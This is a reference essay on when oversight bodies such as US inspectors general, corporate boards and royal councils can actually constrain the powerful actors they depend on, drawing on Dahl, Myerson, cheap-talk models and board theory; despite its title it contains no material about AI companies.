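# Can an oversight body constrain the powerful actors it depends on? Evidence from history and from AI companies

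## What an overseer depends on, and what counts as a constraint

Oversight bodies advise, check or restrain other actors. They include company boards, auditors, royal councils, ethics committees and government watchdogs. Many of them rely on the actor they oversee. For example, a king chooses his councillors, and a company pays its auditor. Here, an *overseer* is any body or person with such a job, and the *patron* is the powerful actor that the overseer both watches and needs.

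Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US federal agencies, have a strong mandate but a weak position. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counts 70 statutory inspectors general. They hire their own staff, conduct audits and investigations, and report directly to Congress. The U.S. Code's *Authority of Inspector General* entitles them to timely access to all of their agency's records, and the same part of the Code lets them subpoena documents. The founding statute, which the housing department's inspector general publishes as HUD OIG's *IG Act*, forbids an agency's head to stop them from starting or finishing an audit.

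But the president can dismiss them. In January 2025, Donald Trump dismissed 17 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge found it "obvious" that he had broken the law, as Government Executive reported in *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025). She still declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, noting that he could give notice and lawfully remove them again 30 days later.

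The general question is when an overseer in that position changes what its patron does. Listing the overseer's powers won't answer this, because the inspectors general still had all their powers when they lost their jobs.

### Six kinds of dependence

An overseer depends on a patron when the patron controls something the overseer needs to do its work. This can be appointment, removal, money, information, the legal mandate or enforcement, and the same overseer may depend on the patron much more for some of these than for others.

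Someone who appoints their own overseer can choose a sympathetic one, and may never need to pressure them afterwards. The president appoints inspectors general with the Senate's consent, and the U.S. Code requires that they be chosen without regard to political affiliation. Yet Trump's choice for inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, Cheryl Mason, had been a senior adviser to the secretary who runs the department.

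An overseer is less independent if the actor it oversees can dismiss it. Some overseers can be dismissed at will, some only with notice, and some only for a cause such as neglect of duty. Inspectors general are protected by a notice rule, which has proved weak. Congress tightened the rule in 2022, after Trump had dismissed two inspectors general in 2020, according to The Washington Times (2025), and he ignored the tighter rule three years later.

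Money is the most familiar kind of dependence. An overseer has a reason to be gentle with whoever funds it, just as a restaurant critic does when the owner pays for the meal. In 2025 the White House blocked funds that Congress had already approved for the inspectors general's umbrella council, according to a New York Times report quoted in MS NOW's *The ugly motivation behind the White House's war against inspectors general* (2025).

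An overseer also depends on what the patron lets it see, and it can't vouch for the rest. A legal right of access may not solve this. The Congressional Research Service (2014) recorded that inspectors general wrote to Congress that year to say certain agencies were refusing them information, and to ask Congress to reaffirm a right that the statute already gave them. The problem can be worse when the patron also controls the overseer's job. The acting inspector general at the Education Department told Congress that officials there were stonewalling an investigation, and Trump later put someone else in the post. Government Executive reported both facts without claiming that the complaint led to the replacement, but any successor can see the risk in complaining.

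The legal mandate creates the overseer and sets what it may investigate. A head teacher who sets up a parents' committee can also rewrite its terms and take the school budget off its agenda. The inspectors general are better placed than most overseers because Congress writes their mandate and the president cannot change it alone, although government lawyers argued in court that the limits on removing them were unconstitutional.

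Enforcement is control over what happens after the overseer reaches a conclusion. A parking warden can ticket the mayor's car, but the mayor's staff decide whether to pursue the fine. Inspectors general likewise issue findings and recommendations but depend on others to act on them.

### The ladder of formal powers

Formal power is what the rules allow an overseer to do, and its forms can be roughly ranked from weakest to strongest. Suppose a town council wants to build a swimming pool and a residents' committee oversees the project. The weakest power is a right to be consulted, since the council may ignore the committee's answer. If the committee can see the contracts and cost estimates, it no longer has to take the council's word for them. If it can publish, voters learn what it found. A power to delay the building for three months is stronger still, because the delay costs the council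 money and gives opponents time to organise. With a veto, the committee can stop the pool. The strongest power is to remove the council's leader, which gives the committee influence over plans that nobody has yet submitted to it.

The lower rungs change what people know or the consequences of a choice, while a veto takes a choice away. This difference also appears in political theory. William Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* compares definitions of power, including one that treats the ability to restrict outcomes as the essence of power. Inspectors general are on the middle rungs because they can see what an agency does and report on it, but cannot delay or forbid its decisions.

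Real authority is the overseer's actual effect on decisions, and it can fall far short of formal power. A committee that can veto contracts but never sees the accounts does not know which contracts to veto. If the council can replace the committee's members within days, a veto may last only that long. The committee may have the right to dismiss the leader but never dare to use it, because the builders and the bank would leave with him. In each case the committee has formal power, but the council would not lose much by defying, replacing, defunding or abolishing it. Later sections treat what the council would lose as the cost of override.

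Two US Supreme Court rulings of 29 June 2026 show unusually clearly that an agency's powers are separate from its members' job security. The court held six to three that Trump had lawfully dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without cause, Michigan Public reported in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper, in *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), interprets the rulings as allowing presidents to remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, while the Federal Reserve keeps its independence. Removal at will leaves a commission's powers over companies unchanged, but it means commissioners risk losing their jobs if they cross the president.

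An overseer can also have more authority than its formal rights give it. An adviser with only the right to be consulted may have great authority if resigning publicly would bring down the government.

### A test for constraint

A constraint is a change in the patron's conduct that the patron did not want and would not have made without the overseer. The second condition comes from Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), which proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B "would not otherwise do". Dahl gave the example of a man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody thinks he is powerful, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who turns traffic off its usual course does have power over the drivers.

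Dahl made the idea exact with two probabilities. Let p₁ be the chance that B acts in a certain way if A intervenes, and p₂ the chance that B acts in that way if A does nothing. The amount of A's power is the difference:

M = p₁ − p₂

His example was a student, Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so M is zero. A threat to fail Jones in the course raises it to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a son reliably goes swimming instead if he is asked to mow the lawn.

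For an overseer, p₁ is the chance that the patron drops a plan with the overseer in place, and p₂ is the chance that it would have dropped the plan without the overseer. A board that approves a decision to cancel a failing product scores zero on Dahl's measure if the managers had already decided to cancel it. Unlike Dahl's measure, the definition of constraint also requires that the patron did not want the change. Otherwise, every useful piece of advice would count as a constraint.

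### Three traps in measuring it

The probability p₂ belongs to a world that nobody observes, and most mistakes about oversight are mistakes about that world.

Advice that the patron already wanted looks like influence. Dahl ran into this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. A senator who guessed how the majority would vote and voted with it, whom Dahl called the chameleon, would rank at the top. A senator who always copied one powerful colleague, whom he called the satellite, would rank as high as that colleague.

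*Trump Is Turning Government Watchdogs Into MAGA Lapdogs*, a Daily Beast opinion piece by a critic who once chaired the inspectors general's council, describes a similar recent case. It objects that the Labor Department's inspector general joined the acting labor secretary in directing financial institutions to freeze nearly $1 billion in unspent funds connected with unemployment insurance fraud. The point holds whatever one thinks of the policy. The directive may well have influenced the banks, but it cannot count as a constraint on the department, because the department's own chief signed it. The remedy is a dated record of who wanted what. Dahl made it a condition of power that the attempt to influence someone come before that person's response.

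Restraint in advance causes the opposite error. A patron that expects a clash may trim its plans beforehand, leaving the overseer nothing to object to. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions, a phrase that appears in a chapter title of his *Man and His Government*. A hypothetical company would launch ten risky products a year if it had no review board. Because its managers expect trouble, they drop eight and submit two, and the board blocks one. The minutes show a single veto, but the board has prevented nine launches. At a second company, the managers fear nothing and submit all ten, and the board again blocks one. This board has the same veto record but has prevented only one launch.

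The right way to measure a board's influence is to compare its company with one that has no board and expects none. Comparing what happens when the board objects with what happens when it stays silent would miss most of that influence, because the board may be silent when the company has already changed its plans to avoid an objection. A board may also stay silent because it expects to lose.

A patron's defiance of an overseer is also more visible than its compliance. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, which documents the dismissed inspectors general's lawsuit, had a long list of filings by July 2026, and the case was still open. When an official quietly drops a bad contract because an auditor asked about it, the file may contain one line about it, or nothing. A history based on scandals and lawsuits will therefore make oversight look weaker than it is.

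Counting an overseer's output gives some information about how well it constrains others. Katz and Alms (2026) reported in *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* that the inspectors general of cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the fiscal year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. That is a large drop in activity, but it is harder to say how much misconduct went unchecked as a result, because one audit may stop a fraud while another goes unread.

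### Constraint, information and legitimacy

An overseer can be useful to its patron without restraining it, by giving it information or legitimacy. A restaurant hygiene inspector informs the owner when she tells him that a fridge runs too warm, which he didn't know and is glad to fix. She constrains him when she orders the kitchen to close on a Saturday night and he closes it against his wishes. She gives him legitimacy when he puts her certificate in the window and it brings in diners who know nothing about his fridge. A patron gains legitimacy when other people trust it more because the overseer exists.

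We can tell information from constraint by asking whether the owner would have done the same if he had heard the same facts from someone he could safely ignore. He would have fixed the fridge on a friend's advice, but he would hardly have closed on a Saturday. Real cases are often mixed, because a patron may come to accept a finding it first resisted, and it then has every reason to say it agreed all along.

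The legitimacy an inspector provides can become a constraint if the owner needs her certificate and she can really withhold it. If he gets the certificate whatever she finds, he gains the diners' trust without having to meet any standard. The diners may then be worse off than with no inspector, because they have stopped checking for themselves. The former council chair made a related argument that whistleblowers, Congress and the public can rely on government watchdogs because they appear impartial. People would therefore keep relying on an overseer that had lost its independence but still appeared independent.

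### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

No method observes p₂ directly. Even in the US Senate, where votes are public, Dahl and his colleagues had no systematic record of what senators had done before a vote, so they had to use the vote as a stand-in. Dahl defended his definition modestly, arguing that researchers may have to work with defective measures, but the definition at least lets them see where the defects are.

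Researchers can use formal theory to work out when a patron would rationally accept a limit and when an overseer who fears dismissal would still speak up, but not how often those conditions hold. Experiments come closest to measuring how likely each outcome is, because a researcher can randomly vary one thing, such as who pays an auditor, and compare the results. But experiments can't cover every case, since nobody will randomly assign watchdogs to presidents. Statistical studies cover hundreds of boards or central banks whose decisions have real consequences, but patrons who choose independent overseers probably differ from those who don't, and some of them would have behaved well anyway. In a historical case, minutes or drafts can show what a ruler intended the day before an adviser objected, but such records survive mostly for quarrels that somebody thought worth recording.

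## Theory of why a powerful actor would accept limits

Few people rely on the promises of a patron that can break any promise. Suppose a prince asks a merchant for 1,000 gold coins to fight a war and offers to repay 1,200. If he loses, he can't pay, and if he wins, he does better by keeping the money because nobody in the country can make him pay. The merchant foresees this and refuses, even though both men would have gained from the loan. The prince has the same trouble when he recruits officers with promises of land or asks a rival family to become his ally.

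A promise is a credible commitment when the person who makes it would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. A prince can make his promise credible by giving someone else the power to hurt him if he breaks it. If he borrows from merchants whose assembly controls next year's taxes, he has a reason to repay them this year. Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power* makes this argument about the English Crown, which became better at winning wars after it accepted limits on its own power.

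A prince wants a limit on his power while he is borrowing and resents it once he has achieved what he borrowed for. A body he created willingly can therefore still constrain him later, by forcing a decision on him that he does not want. The body is best judged by what it does after he has the money.

### How a council makes a promise believable

*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) models this problem as a game between leaders and the captains who fight for them. Whoever rules an island collects its revenue. Challengers arrive at random, and the ruler must beat each one in battle to stay in power. The captains would rather not fight, and do so only because they expect to be paid afterwards. In peacetime the ruler can govern without them, so he is tempted to stop paying them.

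The chance of victory depends on numbers. A leader with n captains beats a rival with m captains with probability

p = nˢ / (nˢ + mˢ)

where s measures how much a larger force helps. In Myerson's worked example s is 1.5. Counting time in years, the island yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, fighting costs each captain 5, and everyone discounts future income at 5% a year. If both sides have 30 captains, each side wins half the time. A captain then needs 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile, and 30 captains cost the ruler 75 of his 90.

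The value of ruling is the ruler's yearly surplus divided by the sum of the discount rate and the yearly rate at which challengers overthrow him. Suppose the discount rate is 0.05 and the ruler faces 0.2 challenges a year. If he pays his captains, he keeps 15 a year and loses half the challenges, so his position is worth 15 / (0.05 + 0.1) = 100. If he pays nobody, he keeps all 90 but is sure to lose to the next challenger, so his position is worth 90 / (0.05 + 0.2) = 360. He would therefore rather cheat his captains, and since they can work this out too, they never fight for him.

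Whether the leader can escape this trap depends on what his captains learn about one another. An absolute leader, in Myerson's sense, deals with each captain separately. If he cheats one, that captain can desert, but the others never hear of it. The leader can therefore secretly trim his payroll, and every captain has to worry that the army is smaller than he was told. In the example, an absolute leader can't keep any captains once his rivals have more than about 12 captains.

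Suppose instead that the captains meet regularly at the leader's court. If he cheats one of them, they all find out, and they all stay at home when the next challenger arrives. Even a captain's absence from court can alert the others. Myerson calls this a weak court, because the captains can withhold their help but can't bring on a challenge themselves. A weak court works against small rivals. By Myerson's formulas, a leader with 20 captains facing rivals with 10 would win about 74% of his battles, and his position would be worth about 550, more than the 360 he could get by cheating. But the court fails once rivals have more than about 16 captains, because the leader then has to pay so much, for so uncertain a future, that he prefers to take all the revenue until somebody overthrows him.

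With a strong court, the ruler falls as soon as his captains lose confidence in him. He therefore does better by paying them and getting 100 than by cheating and getting nothing. Leaders with strong courts can raise forces against rivals with up to 38 captains, and competition between them leads to 30 captains each. A leader with a weak court, or none, can't recruit anyone against a force of that size. Myerson shows this holds for a wide range of values of s. A leader who wants power therefore does best by setting up a body that can remove him.

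The captains in this model have no written powers. Their authority depends on hearing about a betrayal, expecting each other to act on it, and being hard to replace. If the leader could recruit new captains freely and at no cost, he would have no reason to pay the old ones, so Myerson concludes that the captains have to monitor and regulate his recruiting. A patron that can pick and dismiss its overseers as it likes is in the same position as a leader who can recruit freely.

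A court that can depose a leader might also demand more than he promised. Myerson works out the extreme case, where supporters insist on equal shares. They admit fewer members because each newcomer takes a full share, so the same numerical example gives forces of 18 rather than 30. How much the leader keeps depends on what the courtiers have come to expect of him and of each other, which the mathematics doesn't determine. A patron may reasonably fear that a body strong enough to enforce one promise will demand others.

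### Why the supporters must be able to revolt

Boix and Svolik (2013) argue in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government* that a dictator's allies can't easily tell whether he is sharing power as agreed or secretly accumulating it. They might notice a power grab too late, or revolt over a false rumour. Parties, legislatures and advisory councils make his conduct easier to monitor. This can also benefit the dictator, because allies who can check that he is keeping the deal have less reason to plot against him.

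An ally who detects a betrayal gains little if he can't respond to it. Boix and Svolik argue that power-sharing institutions succeed only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Imagine a dictator who shares power with three governors, each with his own troops. Their council reviews every senior appointment, and if the dictator dismissed one governor, the other two would march on the capital. Over ten years he moves the troops under his own command. The council still meets and reviews appointments, but he can now ignore it without risking a revolt.

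Myerson puts more weight on beliefs. The same captains with the same weapons can be a strong court or powerless, depending on whether each expects the others to act. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, an earlier working paper (Boix and Svolik 2009), argues instead that the allies' political opportunities decide whether the threat is credible. The difference affects how to design an oversight body. If the allies lack shared expectations, regular meetings and a clear public line that the patron must not cross could be enough. If they lack opportunities, they need resources that the patron can't take away. The governors in the example needed both shared expectations and resources, and could no longer constrain the dictator when they lost one.

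Meng, in *Accessing the State*, reaches the stricter conclusion that institutions constrain an autocrat only when they give other members of the elite access to the state and so create potential challengers. The journal version explains that people in high office gain money, power and prestige, and gradually build their own support. An appointment can therefore weaken the ruler who makes it, which is also a reason to refuse to make one. Allies who can punish a ruler for breaking a promise can also attack him when he has kept it. Paine points out that sharing power increases the threat to the ruler, so it does not clearly solve the commitment problem.

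### When obeying is the cheapest choice

These models concern rulers and armed followers, but their logic can be carried over to overseers in general with a simple condition. It is a simplification made for this reference, and none of these authors proposed it. The patron obeys when

c ≤ min(D, R)

Here c is what the patron gives up by obeying, D is what it expects to lose by openly defying the overseer, and R is what it expects to lose by replacing or abolishing the overseer. The patron's expected loss from overriding the overseer is the smaller of D and R.

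Suppose a company's review board objects to a new product. Dropping the product would cost the company $10 million in profit. Launching it against the board's ruling would cost $15 million in lawsuits and lost customers, but dissolving the board first would cost only $6 million in bad publicity, so the company dissolves the board. If a lender had the right to call in a loan when the board was dissolved, dissolving it might cost $12 million, and the company would drop the product instead. The table gives these two cases and two others, in millions of dollars.

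| Cost of obeying (c) | Cost of defiance (D) | Cost of abolition (R) | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 6 | Abolishes the board |
| 10 | 100 | 6 | Abolishes the board |
| 10 | 15 | 12 | Obeys |
| 20 | 15 | 12 | Abolishes the board |

In the second row, lawyers strengthen the veto so that defying it would cost $100 million. Nothing changes, because removing the board for $6 million was already the company's cheaper option. In the last row, the product is worth twice as much, and a board that could have stopped a smaller project can't stop this one. An overseer's record on small matters is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a large one.

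Argentina's Supreme Court is an example of a body with strong formal powers whose members were easy to remove. *The Political Origins of Institutional Weakness*, by Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo, describes research by the political scientist Gretchen Helmke on the court's dealings with presidents. The justices formally had life tenure, but governments routinely broke that rule for much of the twentieth century. Helmke found that justices tended to vote with a president early in his term and, near the end, to side with whoever they expected to succeed him. This is what one would expect if the justices were paying attention to who could remove them. Some rulings against a president may therefore have been early deference to the next one.

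The condition is a simplification. D and R are the patron's own estimates, so a patron that wrongly thinks nobody will mind may abolish a body and regret it. The condition also treats each decision separately, although abolishing a board removes its future objections too. If abolishing the board would cost the company $12 million, the company would obey a single objection that cost it $10 million. But if it expects three such objections, obeying them would cost $30 million, and abolishing the board would be cheaper. To last, an overseer needs an R that is large compared with the total cost of obeying its likely objections.

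A patron can also escape limits less openly than by defying or abolishing its overseer. Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo (2019) recount in *Understanding Institutional Weakness* that Latin American governments that wanted more flexible labour markets during the 1990s kept their labour laws on the books but enforced them less. A patron can also withhold money from an overseer or wait for a difficult member's term to end. Each option has its own disadvantages for the patron, which will look for the one that harms it least.

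### What can undo the limit

An overseer can rarely make D and R large on its own. The loss usually comes from other people, such as lenders who stop lending or staff who leave, and they have to notice what the patron did and respond together. If only one lender stops, another may take its place. Patrons can also obstruct this coordination. Myerson acknowledges that Ivan the Terrible and Stalin abused their own courtiers, and explains that a tyrant can sow enough suspicion among his followers to stop them from acting together against him.

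Stalin is an awkward case for the theory because he did find supporters on his way up. Myerson argues that they must have misjudged what he would do once in power, and that the secure privileges of the Soviet elite after his death are closer to the normal pattern. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since any ruler who accepts no limits can be explained as a mistake by his supporters. The theory explains why ambitious leaders have good reason to accept limits, but not how often supporters see far enough ahead to insist on them.

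Even a strong court may protect only its own members, because a leader can cheat people whom the courtiers regard as outsiders without losing support. Similarly, investors who can bring down a company's managers will protect their own money, but they will protect the company's neighbours only if they would also leave over harm to those neighbours. Myerson allows for wider protection, since supporters may treat a breach of the constitution as if the leader had cheated one of them, particularly if he had always promised them that he would obey it. Legal protections can also spread. Myerson traces the English common law to Henry II's need, around 1160, to treat former supporters of both sides in a civil war equally, and notes that its rights later reached more of the population.

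The limit can also weaken as the patron's needs change. A company that must raise money every year has to keep its investors' trust, but once it can live on its own profits, R may fall even if no rule changes. Similarly, in Myerson's model, a weak court can sustain only a small force when challenges are very rare, because the captains' threat to stay at home lies far in the future. A strong court doesn't have this problem, since its members don't need to wait for a challenger.

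Finally, a patron may want only the appearance of a limit. Brinks and colleagues call an institution insignificant if everyone complies with it but would have acted the same way without it. A board that may veto only what the patron never planned to do would fit that description, even though the patron would always comply with it. Such bodies are easy to build when the patron makes the appointments. Magaloni, in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that legislatures and courts inevitably respond to the interests of whoever appoints them, and that a dictator makes a more believable promise by handing control of government posts to a party. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators' advisory bodies are often structured to fail at their job.

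An empty limit shouldn't fool the merchant in the first example, who stands to lose 1,000 coins and will want to know whether the assembly really controls the taxes. It is more likely to fool people who have less at stake in any one promise or can't see how the body operates, such as customers and voters. A patron that mainly needs their approval has much less reason to create a body that could hurt it.

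## Theory of what dependence does to advice and monitoring

A patron that would lose too much by abolishing its overseer can still weaken it by withholding information, influencing who joins it, or rewarding it for staying quiet. Economists have modelled all three methods, mostly for company boards, and their models differ on whether a more independent overseer does a better job.

### What a patron will admit when nobody can check

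Suppose a railway company has built a new train and a safety board must set its speed limit. Only the company knows the highest safe speed. As far as the board knows, any speed from 0 to 300 km/h is equally likely. The board wants the limit to match the safe speed, because a higher limit risks a crash and a lower one makes the train slower than it needs to be. The company wants a limit 15 km/h above the safe speed. It can tell the board anything it likes, and the board has no way to test the train.

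Economists call this cheap talk, which means communication that costs nothing, commits nobody to anything and can't be verified. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a biased sender can convey to a receiver who knows about the bias. Here the patron is the sender and the overseer is the receiver. The standard example puts the true state, t, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the receiver takes action a, the two sides lose:

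receiver's loss = (a − t)²

sender's loss = (a − t − b)²

where b is the sender's bias. If 300 km/h counts as 1, the company's bias is 0.05.

The board can't simply believe the company's figures, because the company would then add 15 km/h to the true figure. If the board subtracted 15 km/h to correct for this, the company would add 30.

But the company can make vague statements that the board has good reason to believe. Suppose it describes the train as "slow" if the safe speed is below 40 km/h, "medium" if it is between 40 and 140, and "fast" if it is higher. The board sets the limit in the middle of each range, at 20, 90 or 220 km/h. A company whose train is safe at 140 would like a limit of 155. It would get 90 by saying "medium" and 220 by saying "fast", and both are 65 km/h from the limit it wants. If the safe speed were slightly lower, the company would prefer "medium", and if it were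 slightly higher, "fast", so it never gains by lying. On the scale from 0 to 1, the cut-offs are about 0.133 and 0.467.

For this to work, each range must be 4b wider than the one below it, which is 60 km/h here. The three ranges are 40, 100 and 160 km/h wide. A fourth message wouldn't fit, because even if the lowest range had almost no width, the four would need 0 + 60 + 120 + 180 = 360 km/h, and only 300 km/h is available. When b is 0.25 (75 km/h), the second range would have to be 300 km/h wider than the first, so not even two messages fit and the board learns nothing.

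The table shows how quickly the information disappears. The typical error is the square root of the average squared gap between the limit and the safe speed.

| Bias (b) | Extra speed the company wants | Most messages possible | Board's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15 km/h | 3 | 38 km/h |
| 0.10 | 30 km/h | 2 | 53 km/h |
| 0.25 | 75 km/h | 1 | 87 km/h |

An overseer in this position also learns more from bad news than from good news. An admission that the train is slow narrows the safe speed to a range 40 km/h wide, while a claim that it is fast leaves a range 160 km/h wide.

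The company's bias hurts the company too. If it could commit to telling the truth before it knew how the train would perform, the limit would always be 15 km/h below what it wanted. With three vague messages, the limit typically differs from what it wants by about 41 km/h. Like the prince dealing with the merchant, the company would gain if others believed its promise of honesty, but they have no reason to.

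Three messages is only the best case. If the board ignores whatever the company says, the company has no reason to say anything meaningful, and this situation can persist. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the sender learns the state, both sides would prefer the arrangement with the most messages, but nothing guarantees that they will reach it. In their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof that such arrangements exist, and the theorem still holds.

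Hard evidence changes the result. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a second family of models, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose the railway has certified test results that it may show or hide. A company with a 300 km/h train will show them. The board then assumes that any company hiding its results has a slower train, so a company with a 290 km/h train shows its results too, and so on down the scale. Eventually, the board assumes that any company hiding its results has a train that is unsafe at any speed.

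That argument requires the board to know that the results exist. A company can avoid the problem by not running the test. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, studies a sender who must pay for information, and finds that the sender passes on everything it learns but chooses not to learn what it would want to hide. An overseer with full access to such a company's files would find them accurate but incomplete. The overseer may therefore need the power to order tests as well as the right to see results.

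### Who decides when only one side knows

The railway's board chose the speed limit itself, but many overseers only approve or reject what the patron proposes, and they may approve nearly everything. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why, building on the sociologist Max Weber's observation that officials can control an organisation they don't own.

In their model, a board has the formal right to choose a project, and a manager looks for one. There are at least three possible projects, which look identical until somebody investigates. The board learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the manager does so with probability e. If the board knows, it picks its own favourite. If only the manager knows, the board accepts the manager's proposal, because choosing blindly might land it with a disaster. The manager therefore gets his way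 with probability

(1 − E) × e

Suppose a part-time board can legally overrule its manager on any decision, but is well informed about only 20% of decisions, while the manager is well informed about 90%. The board gets its preferred option 20% of the time. The manager gets theirs when the board isn't well informed but the manager is, which is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time. In the remaining 8% of cases, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

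Anything that lowers E gives the manager more real authority. Overseeing many projects lowers it because the board has less time for each, and urgency lowers it too. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it. They also suggest, without modelling it, that a manager might submit a self-serving proposal late to leave less time for scrutiny. A wary board might then treat lateness as a warning.

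The board in this model approves whatever the manager proposes because his favourite project never leaves it worse off than doing nothing. For an overseer that fears serious harm, refusing may be the safest choice when it knows little. Aghion and Tirole discuss a version in which one of the plausible projects would lose the board money and the manager can prove which one it is. An uninformed board can then use its veto to get information by refusing to approve anything until he has ruled that project out, though it still can't pick the best project.

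In this model, closer scrutiny makes a manager put less effort into finding good projects, because he expects the board to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes. In that case, more checking simply makes people behave better. Tough oversight is therefore easier to justify for an auditor looking for fraud than for a board judging an unfamiliar product.

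### How success weakens a board

The discussion so far has assumed that the overseer's loyalties are fixed, but a patron can often influence who joins the body that watches it. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models board appointments as a negotiation, open or unspoken, between the chief executive and the existing directors. The chief executive's bargaining power depends on how able she seems compared with possible replacements, and the directors update their estimate of her ability as results come in.

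Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's directors think their chief executive earns it $10 million a year more than the best available successor would. She wants an old friend to fill a vacant board seat, and the directors expect his weak scrutiny to cost the company $15 million a year. They refuse, even if she might resign over it. After three excellent years, they estimate her advantage at $40 million a year and agree to appoint him. The compliance condition from the theory of credible limits applies with the roles reversed, because the overseers give way when losing the patron would cost them more than obeying her.

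Each concession may be reasonable when the directors make it, since a very able executive needs less monitoring. But good results can come from luck, and a director who is the executive's friend keeps his seat after the luck ends. Bad results weaken her bargaining position and let the directors insist on tougher colleagues, but by then she has had several years with a lenient board. The board is weakest after a long run of success, when investors and lenders are also most willing to fund her largest plans.

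Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, reviewed the empirical research and found that boards appear to change with the chief executive's bargaining power. This makes it hard to measure the effect of independence by comparing companies' profits, because a company's success may have produced its friendly board rather than the other way round.

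The model assumes that the directors can replace the chief executive. A founder who controls most of the shareholders' votes doesn't need to bargain with them, and can appoint friends to the board regardless of how the company performs.

### Why executives tell strict boards less

A board may also be friendly because the owners want it to be. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) starts from the fact that boards both advise and monitor chief executives. A chief executive likes advice because it helps him and leaves the decision to him, but he dislikes monitoring because he values control. The board does both jobs better when it is well informed, and it depends on him for information about the company. If he is candid, he gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to overrule him.

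In the 2005 working paper's model, shareholders first choose how independent a board to elect. The chief executive then learns something about the company's options and decides whether to share it with the board. Next, the board gathers information and decides how hard to monitor. If its monitoring succeeds, it imposes its preferred project. Otherwise, the chief executive chooses the project with the board's advice. A more independent board monitors harder, and beyond a certain degree of independence the chief executive stops sharing what he knows.

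A simplified example with invented figures shows how this can hurt the owners. Losing control of the decision costs the chief executive the equivalent of $10 million. If he keeps control, the board's advice is worth $3 million each to him and the owners when he has shared his information, and $1 million each when he hasn't. If the board takes control, the owners gain $6 million when it is well informed and $3 million when it isn't. The last two columns give average results in millions of dollars.

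| Board | Does he share? | Chance the board takes control | Chief executive | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | No | 10% | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| Friendly | Yes | 20% | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Strict | No | 30% | −2.3 | 1.6 |
| Strict | Yes | 60% | −4.8 | 4.8 |

If both boards had the same information, the owners would do better with the strict one. But the chief executive decides how much to share, and he does better by sharing information with the friendly board and withholding it from the strict one. As a result, the owners get 3.6 with a friendly board and 1.6 with a strict one.

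Adams and Ferreira argue that a board would struggle to punish a chief executive for withholding information, because directors spend too little time in the company to know what to ask for. A chief executive may also be silent because he has nothing to report, and a board that can't tell the difference would punish him for honest ignorance. The same uncertainty undermines the argument that a railway with a slow train would have to reveal its test results, since a silent railway may have no results to reveal.

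Aghion and Tirole reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, a manager whom the board can overrule shares what he knows only if he would gain from a better-informed board. Suppose the board's favourite project would give him, on average, 40% of what his own favourite would, and he has a 70% chance of identifying his favourite himself. He then does better by keeping the board ignorant, but if the board's favourite would give him 80%, he does better by informing it. Formal power over an informed person therefore reduces candour when the two sides want very different things, but not when they mostly agree.

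A board that is good for shareholders may still be bad at constraining the chief executive. In the table, the strict board takes the decision away from the chief executive 30% of the time even when he tells it nothing, while the well-informed friendly board does so 20% of the time. Other figures could reverse that ranking. But Adams and Ferreira ask which board makes a company most valuable to its shareholders, and a friendly board can do that through good advice while preventing very little.

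### When the overseer and the overseen make a deal

An overseer that finds out the truth may still keep it to itself. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses organisations with three levels: a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who reports on the agent. The agent and the supervisor can form a coalition against the principal, which may greatly reduce both the effort put into supervision and the information that reaches the principal.

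Suppose a city hires an inspector to check a builder's concrete, and a report of bad concrete would cost the builder $100,000. He could pay the inspector to hide her test results, but secret payments are risky and awkward, so assume each dollar he spends is worth only 60 cents to her. He would spend at most $100,000, which is worth $60,000 to her. The city can prevent the deal by making sure that reporting bad concrete leaves her at least $60,000 better off than hiding it would. Rules that make the builder's favours harder to deliver, such as a ban on hiring her later, reduce the reward the city has to offer.

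But such rewards make the inspector's income depend on how much bad concrete she happens to find. If she dislikes risk, the city has to pay her extra to accept an uncertain income. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) explains that in Tirole's model, the best contract that prevents collusion has to balance her incentive to report against her need for a steady income.

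The builder could also pay the inspector not to test the concrete at all, which would leave no false report for anyone to discover. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this kind of deal to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. They find that the principal can ignore it when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply, but cannot always ignore it otherwise.

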